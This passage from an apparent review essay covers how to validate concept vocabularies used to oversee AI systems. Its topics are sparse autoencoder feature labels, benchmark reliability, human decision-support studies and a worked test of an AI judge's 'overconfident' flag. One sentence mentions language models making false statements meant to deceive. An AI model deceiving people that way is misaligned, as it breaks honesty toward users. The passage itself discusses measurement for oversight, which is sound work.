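*Discover-then-Name* (2024) automatically names each discovered concept by matching it to the closest entry in a large existing vocabulary, so a truly new concept will get the name of the closest familiar one. Language models can write longer labels, but these can be wrong too. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that people had labelled as verbs related to the human body. A language model labelled it as words for physical actions involving force or effort. The texts that activated it most suggest something narrower, verbs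 that take a body part as an argument.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) tested machine-written names by having a second language model use each name to pick out the passages where the feature was active. When the test included passages in which the feature was only weakly active, 25 per cent of sparse autoencoder features passed, compared with 7 per cent of individual neurons and 4 per cent of random directions. The features were easier to name than neurons or random directions, but most of their names still failed. Newer tools, discussed in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), write whole descriptions of a model's internal state in fluent English. Fluent descriptions may be harder to doubt than short labels, so they need at least as much testing.

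Developers who begin with a list of concepts can also get poor labels from a machine, depending on the subject. Debole and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the best vision-language model's labels for bird attributes were correct. For attributes of celebrities' faces, only 69 per cent of the best model's labels were correct, and it missed a third of the attributes that were present. The models they tested are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

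Experts can choose among discovered concepts, but this brings their own assumptions back in. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) built an artificial dataset that seven different sets of concepts could explain perfectly, and their method found six of them. Accuracy cannot show which set to use, so they propose that an expert pick the one that makes most sense. In hospital data, the method recovered four of five expected concepts, such as a heart rate beyond a safe limit, but missed blood pressure. The test was favourable because the researchers had used those five concepts to define the outcome. If doctors pick the set that matches how they already think, they could reject the one that contains the missing cause of knee pain.

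Even so, discovery is useful for finding candidate concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are suited to finding concepts nobody knew to look for, such as an unsuspected bias in a model, even if other methods work better for known concepts. Before relying on a feature, developers can apply the checks in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the matching behaviour, and the effect should be limited to that concept.

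### Benchmarks for discovered features

Developers also need to know which sparse autoencoder found the better features. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect measures, most of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two.

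One of the two rejected measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation, switches off the features most associated with one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that category more than probes for other categories. At one common setting, repeating the test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds changed the score by 23 per cent of its average. At another, scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse. Scores on the other rejected measure, Spurious Correlation Removal, also fell during training. In an artificial model with known features, some versions of this second measure gave higher scores to worse autoencoders.

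The most reliable measure, sae-probes, tests how well a few features identify known properties of a text across 113 datasets. Its scores varied by only 0.2 per cent between seeds, but it was still poor at separating similar versions of the same design. Of 34 measures and settings, only seven separated such versions with confidence, and four of those measured only how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations.

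Chanin notes that a reliable measure may not be valid. The automatic test of feature names is the measure most relevant to a concept vocabulary, and its scores varied by just 0.5 per cent between seeds. But Chanin could not check its validity against known features, because those features were artificial and had no meaning in words.

Weak measures may also help explain some conflicting results. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and others in which random features did about as well as trained ones on several tests, whereas *SAE-Audit* found a large difference between the two. The tests differed, so both results may be correct.

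### Whether concepts help people decide

Even accurate, well-named concepts are of little use for oversight unless they help people make decisions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to test whether concepts help. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest".

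The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of help. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| | No help | Model's answer | Answer and six concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy. For sparrows, only the versions with concepts were significantly better than no help. Showing concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with showing the answer alone in either experiment. People shown concepts did only slightly better than the model's own 80 per cent.

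Seeing the model's concepts helped people catch some of its mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts but could not edit them were right 68 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer. The sparrow experiment found no significant difference on items the model got wrong. The gain there came mostly on items the model got right, where people with concepts scored about 90 per cent and people without help scored 74 per cent.

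About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so. Participants changed 33 per cent of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5 per cent of the correct ones, so most of the errors remained. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited, accuracy on sparrows rose from 83 to 86 per cent, which was just significantly higher than for people who saw only the model's answer. On sparrows that the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent.

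The people who edited may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But care may matter more when people have to examine an unfamiliar bird. A fairer test would randomly require some participants to check every concept.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers checked the species-level sparrow labels by hand, used only photographs in which every concept was visible, and limited the model to six concepts. A doctor who has to check more concepts, with less reliable labels, may benefit less.

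### What inherited terms offer

Because new vocabularies need so much testing, there is a good case for starting with terms people already use. Professionals know how to apply them, and others can challenge the result. If an insurer refuses a knee replacement because of a low grade, the patient can ask another radiologist to read the X-ray, and a court can hear evidence from both. If the refusal rests on an unnamed feature, an expert can check that the software ran correctly but cannot independently judge whether it was right about the knee.

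Old terms also come with evidence, including evidence of their faults, while new terms start without any. Researchers could compare five versions of the knee grade because doctors had used it for decades. They could calculate how the kidney equation's race coefficient delayed transplants because the equation was public.

Freiesleben also argues that if developers say a model can reason, people will expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well. He therefore recommends starting with an established theory of human abilities that specifies how reasoning relates to memory and other skills, then changing the theory if models turn out to work differently. This lets researchers test these expectations.

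None of this justifies keeping a term that has failed. A familiar name can make a bad measure more persuasive, as "risk" did for the hospital software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly suggests that new terms are useful when existing concepts don't capture an important distinction. "Lie", for example, does not distinguish false statements that a model makes in character from those meant to deceive. Developers could define a narrower term for each, using existing words. For something like AlphaZero's plans, they could publish a provisional new name with examples.

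### Testing one concept

Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers patients' questions. An AI judge flags "overconfident" answers, and a nurse reviews those before they are sent. The hospital could test the concept "overconfident" as follows.

1. State the use. The flag decides which answers a nurse reads first. It does not certify the others as safe, and it applies to answers, not questions. This step would have caught the use of MLCommons rules for answers in a classifier that saw only prompts.

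2. Define the construct without using its label. An answer is overconfident if it expresses more certainty than the medical evidence supports. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends checking as well that a term has no other meanings that could mislead people. Here, some staff might take "overconfident" to mean rude or bossy. This step would have shown that the "specialised advice" label recorded missing disclaimers instead of bad advice.

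3. Check coverage with experts and the people affected. Doctors might point out that an answer can be overconfident because it omits a rare but dangerous cause. Patients might say that they read "usually harmless" as permission to wait. This step would have caught the knee grade's omission of pain.

4. Test convergent, discriminant and group evidence. The judge's scores should agree with ratings from doctors who use a different method, such as listing the evidence for each claim. For discriminant evidence, the hospital could edit answers as Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims. Deleting "may" from an uncertain claim should raise the score, but a more formal tone should not. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) applies the same standard to probes. Equally overconfident answers in English and Spanish should get the same score. The discriminant test would have caught the truth probes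 that rewarded obedience, and the group test would have caught the kidney equation's larger error for Black patients.

5. Compare the score with an outcome outside the vocabulary. Specialists who cannot see the flags could check 1,000 confidently worded answers for factual errors. If 40 of 200 flagged answers are wrong (20 per cent) and 20 of the 800 others are wrong (2.5 per cent), the flag is useful. If both rates are 6 per cent, the judge is probably responding to a style of writing. The check should use the chatbot's original answers, not the versions that nurses corrected. This step would have caught the hospital software that ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients.

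6. Record the version and decide what triggers a review. The record should include the definition, the rubric, the judge model and the threshold, along with each original answer, its score and any change the nurse made. The hospital should repeat the tests when it changes the judge, adds a language or adopts new medical guidelines. If a test fails, the record helps to show whether to rescale the scores, change what the judge sees or change what it is meant to detect. This step would have caught the 133-point drop in essay marks when a new version of the judge replaced the old one.
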